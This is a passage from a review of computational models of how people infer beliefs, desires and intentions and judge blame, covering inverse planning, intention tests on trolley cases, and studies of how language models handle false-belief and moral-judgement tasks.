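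A second experiment reversed the problem. The 176 participants knew which food the student preferred but couldn't see the carts, and had to infer from his path which cart was where. The table gives the correlations with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
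| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model does best overall, but the bottom row gives a reason for caution, since simple movement cues predicted people's judgements about beliefs just as well. Baker and colleagues point out that the cue model's predictions mostly fell into two clusters and missed the variation within each. The cue model also needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and a separate set of 48 for the second, whereas the full model applies the same principles to both. The second experiment is stronger evidence for the full model because the cues did clearly worse there.

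The 0.91 correlation for desires is also less impressive than it looks, because it mostly reflects differences between seven broad types of animation, such as those in which the student checks the far spot and returns. People's ratings of his desires hardly varied within a type. After the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for the 73 individual animations had almost no relation to those ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). The model's predictions within a type did help explain people's ratings of his beliefs.

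### Telling what someone intends from what she foresees

Knowing what a person believes and wants isn't enough to tell what she intends. A general who bombs a weapons factory may foresee that civilians will die and regret it, or may be counting on their deaths to demoralise the enemy. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) note that moral judgements of an action with both good and bad effects can change dramatically depending on which effects the agent intended.

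Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, devised a test for this. It uses an influence diagram, a chart of a decision as the agent sees it, with boxes for the choices open to her, the states of the world they affect, and how much she values those states. Arrows show what depends on what. In the standard trolley case, the choice is whether to throw a switch, which determines which track the trolley takes, who is hit and who dies. If the agent counts each life as one unit, saving the five people on the main track is worth 5, and the death of the one person on the side track is worth −1.

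The test has three steps.

1. Find the plan with the highest expected utility for the agent. Here, it is to throw the switch.
2. List what she can foresee if the plan goes well. Five people live and one man dies.
3. Remove part of the diagram and find the best plan again. If the plan changes, she intended that part. If it stays the same, that part was a side effect.

If the man on the side track were not hit and killed, the agent would still throw the switch, so his death is a side effect. If the five people were not there, she would leave the switch alone, because throwing it takes a little effort and would achieve nothing, so she intends to save them.

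In another case the side track loops back to the main line, and the trolley will reach the five people anyway unless the man's body stops it. His body would stop the trolley even if he survived, but throwing the switch would be pointless if the trolley didn't hit him. The agent therefore intends the trolley to hit him but doesn't intend to kill him. Earlier experiments had found that people think throwing the switch is less permissible on the loop than on the ordinary side track, though the same numbers of lives are at stake.

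This test improves on the one Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used to automate the doctrine of double effect. Their program deleted everything about a victim, so it would misclassify the death of a signalwoman who throws a switch that electrocutes her. The new test can remove her death and leave her hand on the switch. The agent would still order her to throw it, so the test correctly classifies her death as a side effect. Because the diagram represents what the agent expects, the test can also find an intention to kill in a failed attempt. If Grace serves what she thinks is poison in order to kill someone, her diagram includes a death that never happens, and removing that death removes her reason to act.

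Intentions can also cover actions the agent hasn't yet taken. Suppose the trolley is heading for one person, and a switch would send it towards five. A second switch further along would then divert it onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch looks deeply wrong unless the agent intends to throw the second. The model includes the second switch in her plan, so it predicts that she intends to save all six people. The researchers reported no ratings for this case.

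### From intentions to permissibility

An onlooker usually doesn't know how the agent values the people on the tracks. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues handle this with a program that generates many imaginary agents. Most value everyone's life, a few want some or all of the people dead, and some put their families first. The program works out what each would do and discards those who would have acted differently from the real agent. It then estimates the probability that the real agent intended harm as the proportion of the remaining agents who did.

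For example, Hank diverts a trolley away from one stranger and kills two others. It is hard to see why he would do this unless he wanted them dead. If the person he saves is his brother, an obvious alternative explanation is that he cares more about his brother than about strangers. Participants judged his action more permissible when he saved his brother.

The model's estimate of permissibility is a weighted average of two scores between 0 and 1. The first falls as the probability of a harmful intention rises, and gets a weight of 0.8. The second rises with the number of lives saved minus the number lost, and gets a weight of 0.2. Suppose Hank saves five people at the cost of one, and there is a 10% chance that he meant to harm the one. The scores are 0.80 and 0.77, which gives 0.80 overall. If he kills five to save one, and the chance that he meant harm is 60%, the scores are 0.11 and 0.23,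 and the result is 0.13. (The 10% and 60% are invented, but the formulas are the model's.)

To test the model, the researchers gave 100 people online 11 versions of the problem, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. In every version, Hank threw the switch. Participants said whether this was permissible, whether he did it to kill the people on the side track, whether he did it to save those on the main track, and whether he valued all lives equally. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97.

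That is an extremely close fit, but there are reasons to discount it. The model has five adjustable parameters, one of which makes a brother worth 30 strangers to anyone who puts family first, and the paper reports no test on cases left out of the fitting. A version with three parameters still reached 0.95. The cases also don't separate the two parts of the model very well. People were most inclined to think that Hank meant to kill when he killed at least as many people as he saved, or when he killed his brother. So when they condemned him for killing five to save one, they might have been responding to his apparent intention, the number of deaths, or both. The loop track is better evidence that intentions matter because the numbers killed and saved stay constant, but there the model predicts only which case people will judge more harshly.

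The test for intention covers only what someone acts *in order to* achieve, which is narrower than what people call intentional. The chairman who doesn't care about the environment would make the same decision if the pollution were removed from his diagram, so by this test the pollution is a side effect. Yet most people say he harmed the environment intentionally.

Negligence is harder for the model to handle. Ruth, the nurse who injected the wrong drug without reading the label, intended no harm, and the diagram can't represent her duty to read it. Only the patient's injury could count against her. It is also unclear whose expectations the model should use for the number of lives lost. In a trolley problem, the agent and the judge know the same facts, but in Grace's accident they don't. If the model uses Grace's expectations, she is excused completely, but if it uses the judge's, the death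 counts against her. Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors left cases with uncertain beliefs to later work.

### People who don't plan well

Inverse planning assumes that people choose reasonably well, but psychologists have documented many situations in which they don't. Nguyen and Gonzalez object that models based on maximising utility tend to depart from actual human behaviour. The β parameter allows for some bad choices, but it makes them random, whereas real mistakes follow patterns. For example, at the end of a twelve-hour shift, Ruth opened the usual drawer rather than a random one.

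Baker and colleagues answer that their theory describes what observers assume, which may differ from how people really behave. They suggest that demonstrations of irrationality surprise us because we expect one another to be rational. They add that walking to food is an ancient problem, which people may solve efficiently. However, they excluded five of their original 78 animations because the student's path made no sense for a rational agent, so the experiment can't show how well the model handles such behaviour.

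This is a good reply as an account of human judgement, but it doesn't help someone building a machine that assigns blame. An observer who overestimates other people's rationality will mistake a blunder for a plan, and conclude that a nurse who took the wrong vial by accident meant to take it.

A better solution is to model the mistakes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes agents that plan only a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. An observer who expects this can infer what someone was trying to do even from a plan that failed irreversibly. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) add two more kinds of error, confusing a goal with a similar one and slipping while carrying out a good plan. They compared this model with human inferences about agents solving a maze or stacking blocks,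 and concluded that people allow for such limits.

In the coffee example, the 2% includes mistakes of this kind without representing them separately. A model that represented them could raise that figure when the two jars look alike or when Nadia is in a hurry, which would justify a lower probability that she acted on purpose.

Nguyen and Gonzalez instead built a model observer from the general theory of decisions from experience mentioned earlier. It stores the paths it has seen an agent take and predicts new ones from memories of similar situations, giving more weight to recent and frequent memories. They report that its predictions agree well with those of human observers. But it has to observe an agent before it can predict that agent's behavior, whereas inverse planning can yield a conclusion about a stranger from a single action.

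### The cost of considering everything

The number of possibilities an observer has to consider grows very quickly. In the second food-truck experiment, three carts could stand in three places, and two of the carts could be open or closed, which gives 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible worlds. Six carts in six places, with five carts that might be closed, would give 720 × 32 = 23,040. For each world, the observer also has to consider what the student might believe and how he would plan his walk. In *How action understanding can be rational, Bayesian and tractable*, Blokpoel notes that Bayesian inference is intractable unless something constrains it, and asks whether inverse planning could work in situations of everyday complexity.

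One answer is that the theory describes which conclusions people reach, not the steps by which they reach them. Baker and his co-authors suggest that an observer could alternate between estimating the student's desires from a rough guess about his beliefs and using those desires to improve the guess. Planning only a few steps ahead also helps, since the observer no longer has to find the best route to every goal. These shortcuts make each possibility easier to evaluate, but they don't help an observer who has left out the right one.

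### Possibilities nobody listed

In all these experiments, the researchers specified in advance what the agent could want. The student could want Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food, for example, but could not be going behind the building to make a phone call. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) notes that these methods all depend on hand-specified goals, which makes them hard to apply to open-ended instructions.

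Overlooking an innocent explanation can make a moral judgement unjust. Suppose the colleague is diabetic, and Nadia keeps his sweetener in the unlabelled jar. If the observer gives this explanation a likelihood of 80% and a prior of 3%, taken from the 99% for wanting sugar, the probability that Nadia is a poisoner falls from 29% to 16%. An observer who never thought of sweetener would reach the higher figure even though she applied Bayes' rule correctly.

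One could avoid listing possibilities by training a neural network to predict what agents will do. In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network on the behaviour of many simulated agents, then used it to predict the behaviour of new ones. But *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) warns that such networks may solve mindreading tasks using shortcuts that could fail in unfamiliar cases.

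Many recent systems instead use a language model to propose possibilities and Bayes' rule to weigh them. This is close to the combination Apperly and colleagues envisaged. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the language model chooses which mental states to consider, suggests a few values for each, and estimates how likely each value would make the observed behaviour. If the result is too uncertain, the program adds another mental state or looks further back in the story.

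In one example, a florist named Kavya has seen some fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she begins to arrange a bouquet. The program has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. It first includes only the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believes, and arrives at 50%. It then adds her goal and her action, so that starting the bouquet counts as evidence of her belief.

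Across five sets of test questions, this system answered 80.9% correctly, while GPT-4o, the language model inside it, answered 63.4% correctly alone. When people chose the relevant mental states for each kind of question, the score was only slightly higher, at 82.7%. The system still proposes some irrelevant hypotheses, estimates likelihoods incorrectly when several hypotheses are similar, and sometimes fails to identify a relevant mental state.

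The program also requires rather little certainty. In Kavya's case, it accepts an answer if its certainty, after a small deduction for complexity, is at least that of a coin toss. With deductions of the size it used, odds of about two to one would be enough. That threshold is reasonable for a quiz but too low for deciding whether someone should lose her job.

In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) give the language model a more limited role. The model reads the description of a scene and writes a small program that defines what can happen, what the agent can see and what she might want. A separate inference engine does the planning and Bayesian calculation. They ran their system, LIRAS, on the food-truck animations and compared it with two OpenAI models that answered directly. The first row of the table repeats the figures for the hand-built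 model, which come from 73 of the 78 animations.

| | Beliefs | Desires |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built model of 2017 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| LIRAS without the inference engine | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| o3 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.15 |

The third row is the most informative. In that version, the language model wrote the same description of the scene but then estimated the answers itself, and it did hardly better than chance, so the Bayesian calculation was essential. The comparison with o3 is less useful because stronger models have appeared since, and even o3 roughly equalled LIRAS in most of the other tests, in which a player collects keys to reach a gem. But o3 fell clearly behind in a version with an unusual rule that let one key open several doors.

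LIRAS has to be given explicit rules, such as that people can't walk through buildings, and it works only on simple grids. Other hybrids are starting to be used in robots. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person build something without knowing which design she has in mind. A language model predicts what she would do under each candidate design, and the robot compares these predictions with what she does. The robot doesn't have to compute the best plan for every design, so this method also reduces the computation needed for inference. But according to *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), systems in which several language models attribute goals and beliefs to one another are still limited to games and artificial settings.

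How far one should trust a hybrid's judgement of a person depends partly on how much the language model contributes. If the model supplies both the hypotheses and the likelihoods, Bayes' rule only combines its outputs consistently. A model that gave more weight to harmful motives for some groups than for others would pass that bias into the posterior, though an inspector could find it by comparing the numbers the system used for two people who did the same thing.

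### General inference and special knowledge

Most components of these models are not specific to reasoning about minds. Bayes' rule works equally well for inferring a disease from a rash. The planning algorithms in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* are domain-general, and a robot could use them to plan its own movements. Even the test for intention adapts an existing account of how one event causes another.

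The description of agents, however, is domain-specific. In it, agents see what is in their line of sight, form beliefs from what they see, and act efficiently to get what they want, none of which applies to a rolling ball. Inverse planning therefore combines general and domain-specific parts, as did Bello's program for the false-belief task, which ran on general mechanisms but needed a few rules about seeing, knowing and wanting.

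Baker and his co-authors tested only adults, so they can't say when children acquire this description, and they don't claim that people are born with it. *The intentional stance as structure learning* suggests that learners start from a simple template, in which beliefs and desires lead to intentions and intentions lead to actions, and refine it as they deal with other people. With the template, they don't have to discover from scratch what kinds of hidden causes lie behind behaviour. But the template is itself a small theory of minds, so on this proposal learners need some of the special knowledge before they start learning.

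## Language models judging accidents and failed attempts

Baker and his colleagues gave their model a description of how agents see, believe and act, and Bello's group gave the Sue program rules about lines of sight. Nobody wrote anything like this for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These are neural networks that learn to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. Developers then fine-tune them, which means training them further to follow instructions and give answers people approve of. Neither step adds a component for beliefs or intentions. Yet a model given the story of the poisoned coffee will answer questions about what Grace believed and how much she is to blame.

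It may have learned to do this because text about people is hard to predict otherwise. If Maxi was out when his mother moved the chocolate, a good guess at the next line of the story depends on where he thinks it is. *Making sense of transformer success* points out that a reader needs mindreading to interpret sentences with verbs such as "think" and "believe", and so to continue them. Heyes thinks children also learn about minds largely from what people say. But the training text includes textbooks and papers that tell the Maxi story and give the right answer. Passing the test therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned how beliefs work in general or answers correctly because the question resembles others in its training text.

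### The bag of popcorn

The dispute over such answers began in early 2023, when the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models the false-belief tests that psychologists use with children. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. When completing the story, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of 100% to "popcorn" as what Sam would see when she opened the bag, and 99% to "chocolate" as what she believed was in it. Kosinski concluded that the best models did about as well as nine-year-olds.

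Like Grace, Sam relies on a label that is wrong. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed Sam's story so that the label should no longer mislead her.

| Change to the story | What Sam should believe is in the bag | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Nothing in particular | 98% |
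| A friend she trusts has told her to ignore the label | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

A system with this weakness is unsuitable for judging the coffee case. If Grace had filled the jar with poison and labelled it "sugar" to fool her colleagues, the system might well excuse a murderer by reporting that she thought the jar contained sugar.

GPT-3.5 made similar mistakes with a version of the Maxi story. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves it to a box and leaves too, and then both men come back. The model gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, even though he had moved it himself. The story says that neither man knows what happened while he was away, which might confuse some people as well. But even an extra space before one sentence switched one of the model's answers about the transparent bag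 from popcorn to chocolate.

Ullman thinks that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine correctly answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. The altered stories are no harder than the original, and a transparent bag ought to make the question easier, so these failures are unlike the mistakes that people who can multiply make on long problems.

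Kosinski argued that either the tests are good and the models can mindread, or the models can't mindread and psychologists should reconsider the tests. Ullman answers that a test can be good for people and still be a poor guide to machines, because what we conclude from an answer depends on how we think it was produced. A four-year-old who passes hasn't read the research on false belief, as a language model may have.

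Kosinski revised the work before publishing it in 2024. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), he compared 11 models with children from earlier studies. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, to keep the models from relying on memory. The newer GPT-4 solved about as many tasks as six-year-olds do. *Making sense of transformer success*, which cites another version of the paper, puts GPT-3.5 at the level of a three-year-old. Since the estimate fell from nine years to three, it probably depends a great deal on how the researcher tests and scores the model.

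The argument resembles the one about Sarah the chimpanzee, whose success had a simpler explanation than mindreading. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that Kosinski used control trials. But they want researchers to go further by ruling out other explanations, such as associative learning, and building a case from several kinds of evidence, as people who study animals and infants do.

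### Faux pas and the presumption of ignorance

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave a wider set of tests to GPT and LLaMA2 models and to 1,907 people. They report that GPT-4 did as well as people, and sometimes better, with false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. But it did badly at recognising a faux pas, a remark that offends someone because the speaker doesn't know an important fact. For instance, a guest might call the curtains hideous without knowing that the host has just chosen them.

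A faux pas is a small accidental harm, so these results are the closest in the study to Grace's accident. LLaMA2 did better than people on this test, but its advantage proved illusory when the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know the fact. The advantage may have come from a bias towards attributing ignorance. A judge with that bias would rightly excuse the guest, but would also excuse someone who knew about the curtains and wanted to hurt the host. GPT could work out that the speaker probably didn't know, but had a strong tendency to avoid committing to a conclusion the story didn't state.

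Both patterns show how a total score can mislead. Nevertheless, *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers on mindreading in machines, reports that most of the work in the field had concentrated on false-belief tests.

### What changes a model's verdict

A model that identifies Grace's belief must still weigh that belief in its judgement. MoCa, a 2023 study by Allen Nie and colleagues, compared how models and people weigh the facts of a case. They took stories from 24 cognitive science papers and recorded which factors each story varied, such as whether a death was a means of saving others or a side effect. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but weighted these factors differently than people did. So a model can match the average human verdict in one case for different reasons, and then disagree with people when the facts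 change.

The four versions of Grace's story would be a more direct test, because they vary belief and outcome separately. If a model judged as people do, it would condemn the failed poisoning more than the fatal accident, and the death would affect its view of punishment more than its view of wrongness. Three more recent comparisons with people vary other things, so they provide only indirect evidence about accidents and failed attempts.

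In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested models for the asymmetry Knobe found with the chairman. They used 80 stories, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one of the bad cases, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Each model rated from 0 to 10 whether the agent brought about the side effect intentionally. The table compares the ratings of models before and after fine-tuning with those of 22 people, who judged 20 of the stories.

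| | Gap before fine-tuning | Bad side effect | Good side effect | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Raimondi and her colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on human preferences produces the effect. They may be right, but a model that hasn't been fine-tuned is also bad at following instructions, and might give middling ratings to everything. Other researchers found that a newer Gemma model used so little of a rating scale before fine-tuning that they treated their own before-and-after comparison as uninformative. Raimondi and her colleagues also say that models often amplify human biases, but only two of the six fine-tuned models they tested, those with gaps above 3.15 in the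 table, exceeded the human figure.

They then replaced the activity in one layer of each fine-tuned model with activity from the same layer before fine-tuning. At the best layer, this nearly closed the gap, which they take as evidence that the effect is localised. But the replacement discards everything the fine-tuned model has computed up to that layer, so the effect could have built up gradually across those layers. The replacement may also undo other results of fine-tuning, as Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 56% to 46%. Removing the asymmetry is an improvement only if the asymmetry is a mistake, and people may be drawing a sensible conclusion about a chairman who ignores a warning.

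*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. In one, someone can save hostages only by killing a gang leader. The researchers then made the benefits of breaking the rule more explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the agent's family. Nearly every model became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

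The 132 people who answered 20 of the dilemmas did too, but family ties had the largest effect on them (12 points) and explicit benefits the smallest (8 points), whereas most models responded most strongly to the benefits. Sauter and Schirmer add that models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't always respond to the changes as people did. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, agreed with people on half of the original dilemmas, and its responses to the three changes correlated with theirs at 0.40, 0.20 and 0.09. With only 20 dilemmas, though, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so the survey is weak evidence about any single model.

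### Charity towards a whistleblower

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) examines how models guess at people's motives. In the story, a physician, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for services nobody provided. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. The story gives no reason for Bauer's choice. Models rated 12 statements about Bauer's motives on a scale from 1 to 6, and Wu and Shi compared the ratings with those of 867 people in earlier experiments.

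The table shows how far the models' ratings were above or below people's when Bauer reported the fraud. Gemma 4 12B is a small model from Google. The Claude models are Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which Wu and Shi tested in October 2026. The last column covers GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B, which they had tested in June.

| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models | Five other models |
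|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | −0.08 to +1.36 | Within 0.4, but +0.47 to +1.21 for the newspaper | +0.37 to +2.14 |
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 | +0.59 to +2.40 |
| Self-interest | −0.87 to −1.24 | −0.10 to −1.46 | −0.56 to −1.89 |
| Wish to harm | −0.47 to −0.97 | −0.08 to −1.71 | −0.69 to −2.35 |

All ten models rated the whistleblower more favorably than people did. But when Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated Bauer lower on duty and concern than people did, so its ratings were not more generous in every case.

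The difference was larger without a list of motives. In a similar story about an insurance company, between 8% and 16% of people's own explanations mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, depending on what the employee did. At most 1% of Gemma's did. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. The model can evidently attribute malice, but it needs more of a reason than people do.

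In terms of inverse planning, these models start with a lower prior probability of malice than people do. If a harm could be an accident or an attack, they are presumably more likely than people to judge it an accident. Wu and Shi say this makes a model a biased observer. But Bauer is fictional and has no true motive, so the comparison can't show whether the models are too charitable or people too suspicious. Real cases where the motive later became known would be a better test.

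Wu and Shi also tested whether Gemma's internal activity reflected harsher conclusions than its answers did. For each motive, they trained a probe, a simple statistical detector, to recognise the motive from this activity while the model processed 70 everyday events with stated motives. They then applied the probes just before the model rated Bauer, and put both measures on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite one.

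The probes showed little sign of a wish to harm when Bauer went to the compliance office or the authorities (0.10 and 0.16), and the model's ratings were about as low (−0.02 and 0.01). For concern, the probe scores were 0.05 and 0.08, but the ratings were 0.79 and 0.75. Wu and Shi conclude that the model isn't hiding any malice it has detected, and that its ratings indicate more virtue than its internal representations do.

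The first conclusion is better supported than the second. When a sentence gave Bauer a grudge, the rating and the probe's reading for a wish to harm rose by about the same amount, so that probe can detect an implied motive. But when a sentence made Bauer and Schmitt rivals for a job, the rating for self-interest rose by 0.50 and the probe's reading by only 0.03. If the probes sometimes miss motives that the model had to infer, part of the apparent excess of virtue could come from the measurement.

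### Attributing minds to machines

A model that reasons well about other minds might also be expected to attribute a mind to itself. In Bello and Guarini's account, for instance, introspection uses the same machinery as reasoning about others. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the two go together in three small models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B). It compares ordinary versions of the models with versions in which safety training, which discourages models from claiming to be conscious, had less influence.

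With less influence from safety training, the models attributed considerably more consciousness and feeling to themselves, and more mind to other chatbots, robots and animals. Their scores on three mindreading tests didn't change significantly. The largest change, a fall of about four percentage points on one test, came fairly close to significance, so there may be a small effect.

This suggests that developers can discourage a model from claiming to have a mind without making it much worse at reading people's minds. A good mindreading score doesn't show that a model has a mind, or even that it will claim to have one. The result is less of a problem for Bello and Guarini than it may seem, because their account concerns knowing what one believes. A model could report its beliefs correctly while denying that it is conscious. However, Kim and colleagues found that the ordinary versions attributed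 less mind to animals than a sample of 500 Americans did, which might matter if someone asked such a model to judge an act of cruelty to a dog.

### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Distracted adults can say that a harm was an accident and still judge it harshly. Similarly, a language model may correctly answer a question about someone's belief and then fail to use the answer. SimpleToM, a test that Yuling Gu and colleagues published in 2024, checks for this by asking several questions about each story. In one story, a woman takes a tin of crisps to the till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. The test asks whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay or complain, and, once she has paid, whether that was reasonable. Most models of the time did well on the questions about knowledge, worse at predicting behaviour, and worst at judging it.

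The question about whether she acted reasonably is a simple version of the accident case, and anyone who knows that she can't see the mould should find it easy. The first question may be easier for a model because it mentions her knowledge, while the others leave the model to notice that her knowledge matters. Researchers can test this by asking about her belief first in only some trials. If the model's verdict improves only when it is asked about her belief first, the model can work out the belief but doesn't use it unprompted.

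Using mindreading to act requires still more. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) proposes a multi-step persuasion task. To persuade someone, a speaker has to work out what that person knows and wants, then choose what to tell them. A model that misjudges the listener should fail to persuade them, even if it would answer quiz questions correctly. But success might not show that the model understood the listener, since some arguments persuade almost anyone.

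A model's decisions may also depart from its moral judgements. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) examines how models judge whether patients are responsible for their behaviour, decide whether that behaviour caused their disease, and then allocate care. It also cites studies in which models stated one moral position and made decisions that departed from it. If a hospital asked a model about Ruth, the nurse who injected the wrong drug, the model might answer that exhaustion largely excuses her, but still put her first on a list of staff to dismiss. To find out, the hospital would have to test how the model ranks staff for dismissal as well as how it judges Ruth.

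### The roadmap for evaluating moral competence

In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether language models are morally competent. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of one co-author's university, the roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model that excuses Grace performs well, but it is competent only if it excuses her because she thought the powder was sugar.

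*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. The models have effectively memorised the internet, including the standard dilemmas and what people have written about them. Haas and her colleagues therefore want questions the models haven't met, designed so that the expected answer is wrong. They also want researchers to repeat each question in different words and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers when the same question changed from multiple choice to a short open answer.

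A test should also vary many details of a case, only some of which matter morally. Lying to one's husband is usually wrong, but not if it keeps his surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's judgement should depend on the party but not on the day. For the accident with the coffee, such a test might look like this.

| Change to the story | Effect on the verdict if the judge is using Grace's belief |
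|---|---|
| Grace wrote the "sugar" label herself, after filling the jar with poison | Much harsher |
| Grace can't read, but a technician told her it was sugar | Little or none |
| Grace noticed a chemical smell and ignored it | Harsher, for carelessness |
| The tour takes place on a Tuesday | None |
| The question is multiple choice | None |

The first two changes are adapted from Ullman. A model that had only learned to associate misleading labels with innocent mistakes would excuse Grace in the first row too.

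Tests of this kind still give the model the relevant facts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that existing tests highlight the moral features of each scenario, focus on predicting verdicts, and rarely check whether a model recognises that it needs more information. They propose scoring five abilities separately: finding the relevant features, weighing them, explaining what reasons those features provide, combining them into a judgement, and noticing what information is missing. If a report mentioned only that Grace put poison in a cup, a good judge would ask about the label before giving a verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, likewise argue that existing evaluations may not assess the reasoning that real decisions need.

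Haas and her colleagues acknowledge that no test can remove the disagreement between cultures about what is right. They suggest that an international effort may be needed to develop tests for particular cultures. Models add another difficulty because, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without holding any one of them. The paper also notes that people disagree about what "competence" means. If it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it, however they score.

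### A general ability or a set of patterns

Nobody trained the models specifically for these tests, and GPT-4 succeeded at tasks written to be new. Both facts give some support to the view that the models have learned a general ability. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) offers more recent support. It asked eight models to pick out the morally relevant features of cases, then made changes that shouldn't matter. The models listed more or fewer features after the changes, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This is what one would expect if the models had a stable grasp of what was at stake but varied in how they wrote it down.

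Sceptics can cite the extra space that changed GPT-3.5's answer and the opposite answers that models have given in different formats. The oldest of this evidence is weak against current models because GPT-3.5 is long out of date. Ullman compared testing models to filling a basin with holes in it, since a new system arrives before anyone has finished assessing the last. A newer model's success on his altered stories would also prove little, because the stories have been public since 2023. The optimistic result is also limited, since listing the relevant features is easier than giving each the right weight.

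These readings are compatible. A model could have a general ability to track beliefs that works in most stories, but fall back on familiar patterns when a story closely resembles a famous one. Such a model would do best on unfamiliar stories with ordinary wording and make its strangest mistakes on slightly altered versions of famous stories. A model that had learned only patterns should do worst on unfamiliar stories.

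Researchers could also look for the answer inside a model whose internals they can access. They could train a probe to detect whether the model represents Grace as believing that the powder is sugar, then change that representation while leaving the text alone. If the verdict became harsher, it had depended on her belief. This would be like stimulating the RTPJ, except that researchers could repeat it thousands of times on the same system. However, it might be no more precise than brain stimulation. When Wu and Shi strengthened Gemma's representation of a wish to harm until its rating for that wish matched people's, its rating for self-interest also rose almost to the human level.
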